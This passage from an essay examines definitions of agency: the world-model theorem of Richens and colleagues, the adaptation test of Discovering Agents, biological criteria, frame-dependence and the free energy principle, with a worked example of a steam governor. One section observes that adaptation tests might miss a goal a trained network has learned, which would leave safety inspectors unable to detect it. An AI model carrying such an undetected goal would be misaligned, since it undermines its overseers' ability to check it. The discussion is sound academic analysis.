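This exception is better justified than Beta's retreat to convex polyhedra, because Richens and colleagues proved that their conclusion is false for agents that look only one step ahead. Restricting the theorem to longer goals therefore excludes only cases where it fails.

### An agent defined by what the proof needs

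The definition of an agent in this theorem is a proof-generated concept. The agent must accept goals as instructions because the investigator has to vary k, and the limit on failure lets the investigator infer a probability from the agent's choice of button. Richens and colleagues also checked which parts of the definition the proof used. They had required competence at every goal up to depth n, but found that about n simple goals were enough.

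The concept leaves out many ordinary agents. It excludes sponge larvae and chess networks that only try to win, because neither can take instructions. People can, but a person who fails completely at even one of the required goals has a δ of 1, and the theorem then implies nothing about what that person knows. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out environments with irreversible changes, such as permanent death or a wrong push in Sokoban. Researchers have nevertheless found plans inside networks that play Sokoban, so these networks resemble the great stellated dodecahedron, which obeys Euler's formula although Cauchy's proof does not cover it.

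This limits a conclusion that Richens and colleagues drew from the theorem, that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. They proved this only for agents with guaranteed competence in environments of one type. The theorem itself is not at fault, because it covers only systems that meet its conditions.

"Contain" here means only that the information needed to predict the environment is present in the agent's policy and that an investigator can extract it. Richens and colleagues say this does not show that the agent uses the information to plan. Their result is still stronger than the "good regulator" theorem of 1970, which people often cite for the claim that any controller of a system must be a model of it. On their account, that theorem shows only that an ideal regulator acts deterministically, and a regulator that did the same thing in every state would meet that condition.

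They tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The method still worked fairly well. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. This suggests that the definition is narrower than it needs to be. But all the agents learned an explicit model and planned with it, so the experiment shows that the method can extract a model known to be there, but does not test whether an agent trained without one acquires it anyway.

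### Dropping and localising the conditions

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed two of the assumptions. The first was that agents never choose at random. For agents that do, the new proof only works if δ is below 0.5, because an agent that tosses a coin between the red and blue buttons always has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices reveal nothing about the lever.

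The other assumption was that the agent sees the current state. Dropping it leads to the odd result that an agent must know the transition probabilities even if every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes attributes this to the goals in the proof. They have no time limit, so an agent can achieve them as well as possible by moving at random until it happens to reach the lever. It only has to work out which bet to take at the start. The goals also refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an optimal agent in a world where everything looks the same would not need to know the probabilities. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

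This analysis weakens the link between the theorem and planning. Richens and colleagues introduced their agents as systems that carry out long sequences of steps, but the proof relies on their ability to compare two probabilities before they start. Cifuentes also showed that simpler bets are enough, such as one between r successes in a row and s failures in a row, so an agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original definition required.

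Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, criticised the requirement of a single failure rate for all goals. They proved that any suboptimal deterministic agent that acts only on the current state and the goal will exceed any given limit on failure at some depth. They concluded that general agents are not universal. The proof does not cover agents that remember earlier states, though the original definition allowed them and sequences of goals often require such memory. It also doesn't contradict the original theorem, which fixes the maximum depth in advance.

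Lu and colleagues replaced the single guarantee with a separate one for each transition. If an agent does well on a set of goals that depend only on the lever, its choices reveal the lever's probability, however badly it does on other goals. This is lemma-incorporation, since the original proof also dealt with one transition at a time and never required competence everywhere. The new version would cover people and programs that know some parts of their surroundings well and others hardly at all. However, the certification procedure takes the true probability as an input and checks whether it lies in the range implied by the agent's choices, so it cannot certify what an agent knows about an unknown environment.

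*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) turns from an agent's policy to its memory, and examines what the agent must retain from its history. It discusses the world-model theorem alongside a 2024 result by Richens and Tom Everitt, which showed that an agent that adapts well to many changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that this kind of adaptation requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed environment. Transition probabilities are enough to plan for any goal, but they may not show which of two variables that change together affects the other.

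Some later authors leave out a condition when they cite the theorem, much as others did with the coherence theorems. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes language models trained to simulate AI agents' environments, cites it as proof that any agent able to generalise across "a sufficiently broad range of tasks" must have learned a world model. A short-sighted agent that is optimal for every possible next-step goal also handles a broad range of tasks, but Richens and colleagues proved that its choices need not contain a world model.

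## Defining agents by adaptation, and making agency relative to a frame

Some definitions of agency make adaptation the essential condition. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. The paper contrasts a firm with a rock. The firm sets its price to maximise profit, and would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would stay that size if the pipe were wider.

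### A mouse on ice

The formal definition uses a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first directly influences the second. In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The graph has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position, and one from its position to whether it gets the cheese.

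Kenton and colleagues add a second node for each variable, called its mechanism, which specifies how that variable depends on the ones that influence it. The mechanism for position is p, the mechanism for getting the cheese is q, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's rule for choosing. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, lets the mouse learn about the change over repeated trials, and checks whether its rule changes. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese with probability

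pq + (1 − p)(1 − q),

which gives these results:

| p | q | Cheese if it chooses right | Cheese if it chooses left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% | Right |

A mouse that wants cheese will change its rule for choosing when either p or q changes, so the graph gets an arrow from each of these mechanisms to the mechanism for the choice.

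Two more experiments test why the mouse adapts. If the experimenter makes getting cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. If the experimenter instead makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, the mouse stops responding to where the cheese is, so it was adapting because of the effects its choice would have. The procedure therefore labels the choice a decision and the cheese the mouse's objective, without assuming that the mouse is an agent or likes cheese.

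Kenton and colleagues proved that this procedure correctly identifies every decision and objective under five assumptions, one of which is that only decisions have mechanisms that respond in this way. A non-agent that passed the test would violate this assumption, so it could not refute the theorem, just as no solid could refute Alpha's Perfect Definition. The assumption has some independent support, because natural mechanisms usually don't adjust to one another. For example, the law relating altitude to temperature is the same in every country. But nobody can check the assumption for a particular system without already knowing which of its variables are decisions, so the theorem does little to prevent over-inclusion.

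Another assumption excludes two cases that the procedure gets wrong. The procedure treats a human and a robot as a single agent if they share an objective, and it misses a decision that benefits an agent only through another agent's response to the first agent's policy. Kenton and colleagues present both cases and hope to extend the method to them. This is the provisional kind of exception-barring that the Teacher accepted.

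Kenton and colleagues used the definition to correct an earlier analysis. Researchers had suggested that a system recommending online content should aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that such a model is usually built from data on past clicks. If recommendations began to influence people differently, the predictions would change, and the system's choices would change with them. So by their test, the system is influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

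### Rocks, thermostats and frozen networks

Kenton and colleagues object that the definition by Orseau and colleagues, which compares the lengths of mechanical and goal-based descriptions, considers only what a system actually does and so might count the rock as an agent. This seems unlikely, since "it stays where it is" is a very short mechanical description. Their other objection is stronger. When a system such as the mouse makes a single choice between left and right, both kinds of description are about as short as they can be, so we learn little from comparing their lengths, whereas the mouse can still pass the adaptation test.

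A thermostat is a harder case. Suppose someone changes a heater so that it cools the room instead. An existing thermostat will still turn the heater on when the room is cold, so by this definition the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat and the process that created it are together an agent.

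They say the same about networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. After training, the network's weights usually stay fixed, so it will not adapt if its actions start to have different effects. Retraining it in the changed environment would produce a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent and the frozen policy generally does not. A network with fixed weights might be an exception if it keeps a record of recent events and uses it to detect that a lever now works in reverse.

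The table applies the test to these cases and adds one more, a plug that somebody cut to fit a pipe.

| System | Agent on its own? | Agent together with what made it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rock that happens to fit the pipe | No | No |
| Plug cut to fit the pipe | No | Yes |
| Thermostat | No | Yes |
| Network with frozen weights | Usually not | Yes |
| Person | Yes | Yes |

### Whether to count the process that made a system

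Including the creation process resembles the earlier suggestion that the bottle cap and the liver are "downstream from an optimizer", but the adaptation test avoids Filan's objection about the Earth's crust and Holiday Inns. The crust would have formed the same way if hotels had depended on it differently, just as erosion would have produced the same rock if the pipe had been wider. The test also gives a sensible result for Filan's liver, since natural selection would have produced a different liver if different toxins had been common, but not if banks had paid interest differently.

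The clause is therefore principled, since the same test applies with or without the creation process, and including that process doesn't turn everything into an agent. Kenton and colleagues also state both verdicts openly, rather than redescribing the thermostat on its own until it passes. It would be monster-adjustment to include the designers only when a device seemed like an agent.

The clause that counts a system's creation process as part of the system is more informative about trained networks than about thermostats. A thermostat's designers are already agents, so a system that includes them can unsurprisingly adapt. Training adapts a network by adjusting its weights, and the definition draws attention to this. A reader replying to *Discovering Agents*, a forum post in which Kenton presented the paper, objected that most readers think of agents as physical systems and would find it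 strange to count an agent's history as part of it. The reader suggested calling the new concept "consequentialist" and keeping the existing meaning of "agent".

A more serious difficulty is that the definition can miss the goal a system has learned. Kenton and colleagues want to detect AI systems that might pursue harmful goals, and they say that the relevant notion of agency often includes the creation process. But the agent trained in mazes with red doors may have learned to look for red things. Tests would show that the training process adapts to whatever the programmers reward and that the frozen network does not adapt. Neither result would tell a safety inspector whether the network now heads for red things, which the inspector needs to know.

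### Conditions taken from living things

In biology and cognitive science, a common approach bases agency on the way organisms keep themselves going. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), set three conditions. Individuality requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings. Interactional asymmetry requires it to be an active source of what happens between it and its environment. Normativity requires it to regulate this interaction by goals or norms of its own. They tested the conditions on five cases:

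| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Individuality excludes the gas, because its container sets its limits. It also excludes collections that only an observer groups together, such as the table, pen and lamp that make up someone's workplace. Asymmetry excludes the cell and the kitten, because water moves passively through the cell's membrane and the mother warms the kitten. Normativity excludes the tremor, which comes from the person's own body but serves none of their goals.

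Barandiaran and colleagues rejected two simpler versions of asymmetry because of counterexamples. If an agent had to supply the energy for its actions, a bird gliding on the wind would hardly be acting. If an agent only needed more statistical influence on events than its surroundings, a dive off a cliff would be hard to distinguish from a fall, since gravity dominates both. They therefore require only that the system sometimes changes the conditions of its interaction with the environment, as the diver does by jumping and the bird does by moving its wings slightly.

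They asked whether the three conditions were just "an ad-hoc list" to fit their intuitions. Adding a condition for each awkward case does look like Delta's method. They answer with a single definition from which all three conditions are meant to follow. An agent is a network of processes that depend on one another and would run down in isolation, and it adjusts its interaction with the environment in ways that help to maintain the network. The network sets the system's boundary, the adjustments make the system a source of activity, and its need to keep going provides the norms. This defence is better than Delta's because one form of organisation explains why the conditions belong together.

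A candle flame is a possible counterexample to this definition. Its heat melts the wax that feeds it and draws in fresh air, so its processes sustain one another, and one could argue that it adjusts its own fuel supply. But Barandiaran and colleagues also require an agent to compensate for departures from its norms, and a flame does nothing to compensate when its wick gets wet. This requirement is already part of their account, so using it to exclude the flame is not monster-barring.

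Barandiaran and colleagues' definition gives very different results from the adaptation test. They do not restrict agency to living things, and suggest that a network of self-sustaining habits might qualify. But they exclude systems that only follow norms imposed from outside, such as a function a programmer chose for them to optimise. Neither a thermostat nor a typical reinforcement learning system would then be an agent, whether or not its creation process is included. Their clearest example of an agent, a bacterium, might fail the adaptation test. If someone reversed the effect of its flagella and it kept to its usual swimming routine, it would not count as an agent on its own, although a lineage of bacteria evolving by natural selection might.

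### The argument that agency depends on a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, start from these biological conditions but separate normativity from the ability to adapt. They argue from four premises that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame, a set of choices about how to apply each condition.

1. **Individuality depends on a boundary.** Niels Bohr observed that a stick can count as part of the person using it, depending on the activity. The boundary of a learning program could include its whole neural network or only the last few layers. Moving the boundary can change which policy is optimal.
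2. **The source of an action depends on the choice of causal variables.** A wall that a wrecking ball knocks down is not the source of its own movement, while a bird flapping its wings is. But as Kenton and colleagues acknowledged, their test can find a decision with one set of variables and none with another.
3. **Having a goal depends on a rule for which goals are meaningful.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing exactly that, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Something beyond the behaviour has to exclude such goals.
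4. **Adaptation depends on which changes count.** A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, so it adapts if any change in output counts. It does not adapt if only a change in the policy itself counts.

Agency consists of the last three properties, once someone has chosen a boundary. Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on the frame too.

The premises show that people have to make choices before they can apply the definition, but not that every system's status changes with those choices. Abel and colleagues say that "nearly all agents" have several plausible boundaries, and that adaptivity varies between frames "for many" systems. A person might still be an agent in every plausible frame, and a pebble in none. They also call the choices arbitrary, but the examples show only that a system's behaviour does not determine them. There could be good reasons to prefer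 some frames, and the paper leaves open which principles for selecting them are defensible.

The comparison with physics is also incomplete. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and a simple rule converts one to the other. Abel and colleagues have no such rule for agency, and they say they have yet to define a frame precisely or prove their claim formally.

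Barandiaran and colleagues had argued against letting observers draw the boundary. If something is an individual only because an observer distinguishes it from its surroundings, the observer needs another observer to be an individual, and so on without end. This is a good objection to the claim that observers create agents, but Abel and colleagues need only the weaker claim that a measurement requires a stated boundary. Barandiaran and colleagues even provide a rule for choosing one, which is to draw it around processes that sustain one another. They also concede that modellers can often choose whether to treat something as an adjustment of the interaction or as part of it, which is the kind of choice Abel and colleagues describe.

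### What relativising adds to Lakatos's list

Lakatos did not name relativising among the responses to counterexamples. Rho came closest when he redescribed the urchin, but he insisted that his description was the correct one. Someone relativising would say that the urchin satisfies Euler's formula if its faces are triangles and violates it if they are stars, and that neither description is the only correct one. This seems fairer to both sides, and anyone can check both results. But whether the urchin satisfies the formula then has no answer until someone chooses a description.

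Making a definition of agency relative to a frame has the same drawback. If a rock is an agent in some frame, "the rock is an agent" is almost uninformative unless the frame is specified. Defenders can also escape any counterexample by rejecting the critic's frame, unless they state in advance which frames are allowed. The choice of basin in Flint's definition and the choice of language in tests of simplicity raised the same problem.

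In a thermometer example by Kenton and colleagues, the test's result depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the model includes the blueprint, the finished thermometer and the accuracy of its readings, the test labels the blueprint a decision and accuracy the objective. If the model omits the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If it omits only accuracy, the blueprint is again the decision but the thermometer becomes the objective. Kenton and colleagues find all three results reasonable, because they describe the same designer's work in more or less detail.

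### Which frames to allow

One answer is to allow only frames that meet general standards for causal models. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to choose variables that they can measure and change, that cover every possible outcome, and that do not logically constrain one another. These standards exclude poorly defined variables, but all three models of the thermometer could meet them. The reader who replied to Kenton's post also doubted that people can clearly separate ordinary variables from mechanisms. For example, a person can change their whole policy in response to a single event, and other people may anticipate this.

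Abel and colleagues suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour, which would turn Dennett's intentional stance into a rule for choosing frames. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* raises a problem for this proposal, because it treats descriptions that attribute beliefs and goals to a system and descriptions that don't as two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour, not as competing hypotheses. Its companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), adds that the intentional stance is optional and that one can generally interpret a system as an agent in many ways. If so, better predictions could make one description more useful without making the others wrong.

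*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) relativises agency further by making the interpretation part of the agent. A POMDP is a mathematical model of a decision problem in which the decision-maker cannot see the full state of the world. The paper calls the pair of system and POMDP an agent, so one machine under two interpretations is two agents. This is consistent, but instead of deciding which systems are agents, people now have to decide which pairs deserve attention.

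*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) proposes that an author must state which quantities they observe, over what period, and what keeps the system in existence, and may compare two systems only if these choices match. Under this rule, nobody could include the designers when testing a thermostat and leave them out when testing a plug. The rule leaves the choice of frame open, but it prevents authors from switching frames between cases, which would turn making agency relative to a frame into monster-adjustment.

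*Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (2026) adds requirements to the frame itself. There must be more than one option before each act, and the option taken must not be causally determined beforehand. This would exclude an ordinary thermostat, whose reading determines what it does, and also a chess program that always plays the same move in the same position. The paper is a weak guide to which frames other people should use, because its frame would exclude such programs and it is mainly concerned with a claim in complexity theory.

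A result that held in every reasonable frame would answer the worry about arbitrariness more directly. In a reply under his post, Kenton wrote that he expected the presence of agency to survive when modellers merge detailed variables into coarser ones, though he had no results to support this. The paper more cautiously says that the level of detail may affect whether the test finds any agents. The thermometer example partly supports Kenton's expectation, since all three models contain a decision and only its location changes. But a fourth model containing only the thermometer would have no decision, because the test needs a variable for a decision to influence. Any guarantee would therefore have to exclude models that leave out the effects of a system's actions.

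## The free energy principle and the steam-engine governor

Supporters of the free energy principle also start by drawing a statistical boundary around a system. The principle, which comes mainly from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is roughly that anything that stays distinct from its surroundings will look as if it has beliefs about them and acts on those beliefs.

To apply the principle, one sorts all the variables involved into four groups. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, use a single cell as an illustration:

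- Internal states are those inside the cell.
- Sensory states are those of the cell's surface, which the surroundings affect.
- Active states are those through which the inside affects the surroundings, such as the protein filaments beneath the membrane.
- External states are everything else.

The inside and the outside may influence each other only through the sensory and active states. These two groups form a Markov blanket if they screen the inside from the outside, so that someone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking outside:

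p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket).

According to *Markov Blankets in the Brain* (2020), Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in 1988 for diagrams of causes and effects. Suppose clouds cause rain, and either rain or a burst pipe can cause a puddle. The blanket around "rain" contains its cause (clouds), its effect (the puddle) and the other cause of that effect (the burst pipe). The pipe is included because someone who has seen the puddle will think rain less likely after learning that a pipe burst.

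### From a boundary to beliefs

For each state of the blanket, there is a most likely internal state and a set of probabilities for what is outside. If different blanket states go with different internal states, one can pair each internal state with a set of probabilities and call those probabilities its belief. The variational free energy measures how well such a belief q fits a blanket state b:

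F = −log₂ p(b) + D,

where D is the divergence of q from the correct probabilities, given b. D is zero when they match and positive otherwise. The first term is called the surprise, and it is high when b is rare.

Suppose a cell's receptor is on half the time, and food is nearby in 80 per cent of those cases. The surprise of finding the receptor on is 1 bit. When it is on, the free energy, F, is 1 bit if the cell's interior corresponds to an 80 per cent probability of food, and 1.32 bits if it corresponds to 50 per cent. More accurate beliefs therefore lower the free energy. Actions can also lower it, by bringing about sensory states that are less surprising for that kind of system. Supporters call this combination active inference.

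Friston and others first proposed the principle in 2006 as a theory of the brain. They argued that any recognisable system has to keep itself within a narrow range of states despite random disturbances that tend to disperse it. This applies to bodies as well as brains, and in 2013 Friston used Markov blankets to extend the theory to living things in general. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, mention applications to single neurons, bacteria and plants. *From Artificial Intelligence to Active Inference* (2025), an engineering paper about future phone networks, goes further and claims that any system with a Markov blanket can be shown to engage in active inference. The paper is a weak authority for that claim, but if active inference is what makes something an agent, the claim implies that a very wide range of things are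 agents.

### A regulator without a mind

James Watt's centrifugal governor keeps a steam engine running at a fairly steady speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two metal balls hanging from it on hinged arms. When the spindle speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage starts to close the steam valve. The engine then slows down, the balls sink and the valve opens again.

Let ψ be the angle between the arms and the spindle. The engine and governor settle at an angle ψ₀ where

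cos ψ₀ = G/k and (spindle speed)² = g/(l cos ψ₀).

G is the load on the engine, k is a constant relating the position of the arms to the engine's driving force, l is the length of the arms and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the arms are 50 centimetres long and the load is half of k, they settle at 60 degrees and the spindle turns about once a second. If the load drops to 0.4k, they settle at 66 degrees and the spindle turns 12 per cent faster.

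In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor as an example of control without representations. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) contrasts the governor with a computer, which would do the same job by first measuring the flywheel's speed. The governor's parts only push and pull on one another.

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, chose this device to see whether active inference could describe it anyway. They wrote down a model of the engine "from the perspective of a governor":

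ψ = x + noise,
rate of change of x = −α(x − ψ₀) + noise.

On this model, the angle of the arms is a reading of some hidden state x of the engine, and x returns to ψ₀ at a rate α. Apart from a constant, the free energy is then

F = ½[π₁(ψ − μ)² + π₂(μ′ + α(μ − ψ₀))²],

where μ and μ′ are the governor's supposed estimates of x and of its rate of change. The weights π₁ and π₂ are larger when there is less noise. The first term is the error in predicting the reading, and the second is the error in predicting how the hidden state changes.

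The rest of the derivation takes three steps.

1. Make α very large. The estimate μ then moves to ψ₀ almost at once, as if the governor firmly expected its arms to be at that angle.
2. Let the action a change in whatever direction lowers F. Its rate of change is −(effect of a on ψ) × π₁ × (ψ − ψ₀).
3. Set π₁ to k/I, where I is the flywheel's moment of inertia, and set the effect of a on ψ to sin ψ₀. The rate of change becomes −sin ψ₀ × (k/I) × (ψ − ψ₀).

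The last expression is the standard equation for how the engine's speed changes near its steady state, so one can describe the governor as predicting the angle of its arms and acting to make the prediction come true.

Baltieri and colleagues thought that virtually any system might have a description of this kind, which would leave the theory with little power to explain cognition. They did not conclude that governors have beliefs. They considered it a category mistake to look for the model inside the governor, because the noise and the large value of α are assumptions made by an observer. They also noted that one could just as well treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. They suggested that the asymmetry condition of Barandiaran and colleagues might settle which is the agent, but did not pursue the idea.

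The derivation covers only the equation for the engine's speed, and the third step sets constants to make the result match. It is also odd to call ψ₀ the governor's expectation, because ψ₀ depends on the load. Connecting another machine to the engine therefore changes what the governor "expects" without altering the governor.

Still, the description has more content than the utility function Shah gave his twitching robot, because the derivation depends on the governor correcting deviations. If the linkage were reversed so that a faster spindle opened the valve, the engine would keep speeding up, and the same model would predict the opposite. A definition of agents based on active inference wrongly includes the governor, but this does not show that it includes everything.

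### A boundary that does not screen

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) examined Friston's 2013 version of the proof and found that "Markov blanket" had two meanings in the literature. One requires that the inside and outside never affect each other directly. The other is statistical and requires the screening described above. Some writers assumed that the first implied the second.

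Their counterexample has one variable in each group, with random noise acting on all four. Each row of the table shows how strongly the four variables affect one variable's rate of change.

| Rate of change of | External | Sensory | Active | Internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External | −1 | −2/3 | −2/3 | 0 |
| Sensory | −2/3 | −1 | −2/3 | 0 |
| Active | 0 | −2/3 | −1 | −2/3 |
| Internal | 0 | −2/3 | −2/3 | −1 |

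The zeros show that the system meets the condition on influence. But the long-run probabilities that Biehl and colleagues calculated for it imply a correlation of about 0.15 between the internal and external variables even when the two blanket variables are held fixed. The correlation remains because fixing the blanket's present state does not fix its past. A random jolt to the sensory variable affects both the internal and external variables, and they may still show its effects after the sensory variable has recovered. Biehl and colleagues also constructed a system in which the blanket screens off the internal variable from the external one but the condition on influence fails, so neither condition implies the other.

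They then disproved a central step, the free energy lemma, as Friston had stated it. According to the lemma, one can describe the internal and active states as reducing the free energy of a belief that depends only on the internal state. No such belief exists for some systems that meet both conditions, and for others the belief can be arbitrarily far from the correct probabilities. The original proof had inferred that D was at its minimum of zero because its slope was zero, but the slope can also be zero where D is not.

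Aguilera and colleagues asked how common these failures are. They studied linear systems whose parts affect one another weakly, on the grounds that a principle that fails there is unlikely to hold in more complicated cases. With one variable in each group, the dependence that remains between inside and outside is roughly proportional to

(sensory → outside)(sensory → inside) + (active → outside)(active → inside),

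where each bracket is the strength of an influence. This is zero only for special combinations. One is a one-way ring, in which the outside affects the senses, the senses affect the inside, the inside affects the active states and these affect the outside.

The failure can be small. If all four coupling strengths are 0.1, the remaining correlation is about 0.005, and Aguilera and colleagues accept that very weak couplings give an approximate blanket. The derivation's second requirement, that there is no circulating flow between the groups, causes more trouble. In these systems, it means that any two groups must affect each other equally strongly. Living things are rarely so symmetrical, since an eye affects the brain far more directly than the brain affects the eye's input. The one-way ring fails this requirement too.

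Their third objection is that the derivation treats the average rate of change, for a given state of the blanket, as if it were the rate at which the most likely state changes. In simulations with couplings of 0.1, the path calculated from the free energy drifted away from the system's actual path, even with very little noise. In their weak-coupling approximation, the two agree only if there is no noise and the agent senses its surroundings without affecting them.

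### Replies and a different theorem

In 2021 Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied to Biehl and colleagues that the inference appears only on average, for example when researchers average many responses to the same stimulus. Aguilera and colleagues argued by analogy that even if organisms in some setting maximised, on average, the number of genes they pass on, we could infer little from that about how any one organism behaves.

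*Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (Ramstead and Sakthivadivel, 2022) concedes that Aguilera and colleagues found an ambiguity in how earlier papers described changes in a system's most likely state, but argues that the critics misread how surprise and free energy are related, especially at their minima. A separate comment, *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (Sakthivadivel, 2022), agrees that the derivations are largely correct on two of the points. It accepts that the usual version of the principle is unsuitable for certain simple systems, and conjectures that a version about whole paths would avoid the problem.

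Friston and colleagues worked out such a version. A path is the system's whole course over a period, and the new blanket condition holds the path of the sensory and active states fixed. This deals with the jolt in the four-variable system, because the sensory variable's path includes the jolt. More generally, one can write the probability of a system's path as a product with one factor for each group. If the noise in each group is independent, the condition on influence ensures that no factor contains both internal and external states, and the screening follows.

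This is a real repair because the defenders changed the theorem at the step that failed, but the new theorem makes a different claim from the old one. Biehl and colleagues had pointed out that several later papers assigned the belief to the *most likely* internal state for a given blanket, not to the actual one. They called this a different proposal, which their counterexamples did not address. They added that the most likely internal state depends only on the blanket, so it cannot contain more information about the outside than the blanket does. The same applies to the most likely internal path. As with the proofs of Euler's formula, authors had treated several theorems as one.

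The repair also makes the other criticism harder to answer. Aguilera and colleagues had objected that the principle covered too few systems. When the theorem is stated in terms of paths, the screening holds for anything with the right pattern of influences, so the theorem covers more systems that nobody would call agents.

### Sorting things into kinds

Friston and colleagues accept many of these systems. They liken one class of them to a thermostat or a noise-cancelling device and say that the principle "dissolves the bright lines between physics, biology and psychology". They are defending the principle by stretching a concept, as Poinsot did with "convex". If a simple regulator also performs an elementary kind of inference, it does not refute the claim that self-maintaining things perform inference. However, "inference" then no longer distinguishes a brain from a regulator.

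To recover a distinction, they divide systems, which they call particles, into kinds:

- **Inert particles** have no active states.
- **Active particles** have active states.
- **Conservative particles** are active particles with negligible noise, so they follow their most likely paths.
- **Strange particles** are conservative particles whose active states do not affect the inside directly. The inside can register an action only through the action's effects on the senses.

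Friston and colleagues reserve "apparent autonomy or agency" for strange particles, which look as if they infer their own actions as well as the state of the world. They also say that their definitions rule out panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind, because nobody could observe whether an inert particle performs inference. This limits what observers can claim, but the equations still describe the inside of an inert particle as a Bayesian filter, a standard method for estimating hidden quantities from noisy data.

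Sorting systems by their pattern of influences is not ad hoc, since the same test applies to every system, but it does not seem to exclude the governor. We can treat the engine and its load as external states, the speed of the spindle as sensory, the arms as internal and the valve as active. Influence then runs one way around a loop, from the engine to the spindle, the arms, the valve and back to the engine. The valve affects the arms only by changing the speed of the engine and therefore of the spindle. The equation that Baltieri and colleagues use for the arms includes the speed but not the valve. On this division, the governor has the pattern of a strange particle, whose active states affect its internal states only indirectly.

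A defender could reply that a real valve resists the linkage and so pushes back on the arms. But then an engineer could turn the governor into an apparent agent by fitting a valve that moves more easily. A better reply would admit that the pattern is at most necessary for agency.

### Boundaries in the model and in the world

Jelle Bruineberg and Manuel Baltieri, two of the three people who wrote about the governor, also helped write *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). The paper distinguishes "Pearl blankets", which are features of a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be the actual boundaries of things. Anyone can find a Pearl blanket around a variable in a diagram, as with the rain, without claiming that rain has an edge there. The paper objects that writers on the free energy principle moved from the first kind to the second without argument, and so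 made a claim about organisms seem as credible as a piece of mathematics.

*The empire strikes back* (2021), a reply to a prepublication version of the critique, argues that the two blankets are the same construct, applied to fixed sets of data in one case and to changing systems in the other. It also argues that the critics neglected an instrumentalist reading, in which the principle is a useful modelling tool and not a description of what systems are really like.

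The first point does not remove the difficulty. The change of setting matters, because the four-variable system satisfies one of the two conditions that authors had called a Markov blanket and fails the other. Paths bring the two conditions closer together, but the modeller still decides which variables count as inside. The engine and the governor can swap roles, and no theorem about blankets shows which is the agent.

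The second point has more force, and some of Friston and colleagues' wording supports it. They ask whether minimising free energy explains the inside of a system or only describes it, and answer that one can say only that it "looks as if" the inside performs inference, because nobody can observe internal states directly. That reason does not fit governors, whose arms are visible, but the answer does fit a modelling method, which a governor cannot refute.

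Immunity of this kind resembles that of Alpha's Perfect Definition. But stipulating that polyhedra obey Euler's formula gives no one a reason to use the definition, whereas a modelling method is justified by the quality of its models. The objection about averages therefore survives, since a description that diverges from a system's behaviour predicts it poorly. A defender who treats the principle as only a method also gives up the claim that it is evidence that bacteria have beliefs. On that point the instrumentalist agrees with Bruineberg and Baltieri, who had recommended the same modest reading in their paper on the governor.

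Another response to the critics separates being a model from having one. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) argues that the governor *is* a model of its environment from an outside observer's point of view, but does not *have* a model that it uses. A brain that produces predictions and corrects its errors may have one. The paper also proposes that researchers may say a system has a model if that hypothesis leads to testable predictions they would not have made otherwise. This response accepts the governor under the wide concept but, unlike the list of particles, gives an empirical reason for a narrower one.

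### The dispute in 2026

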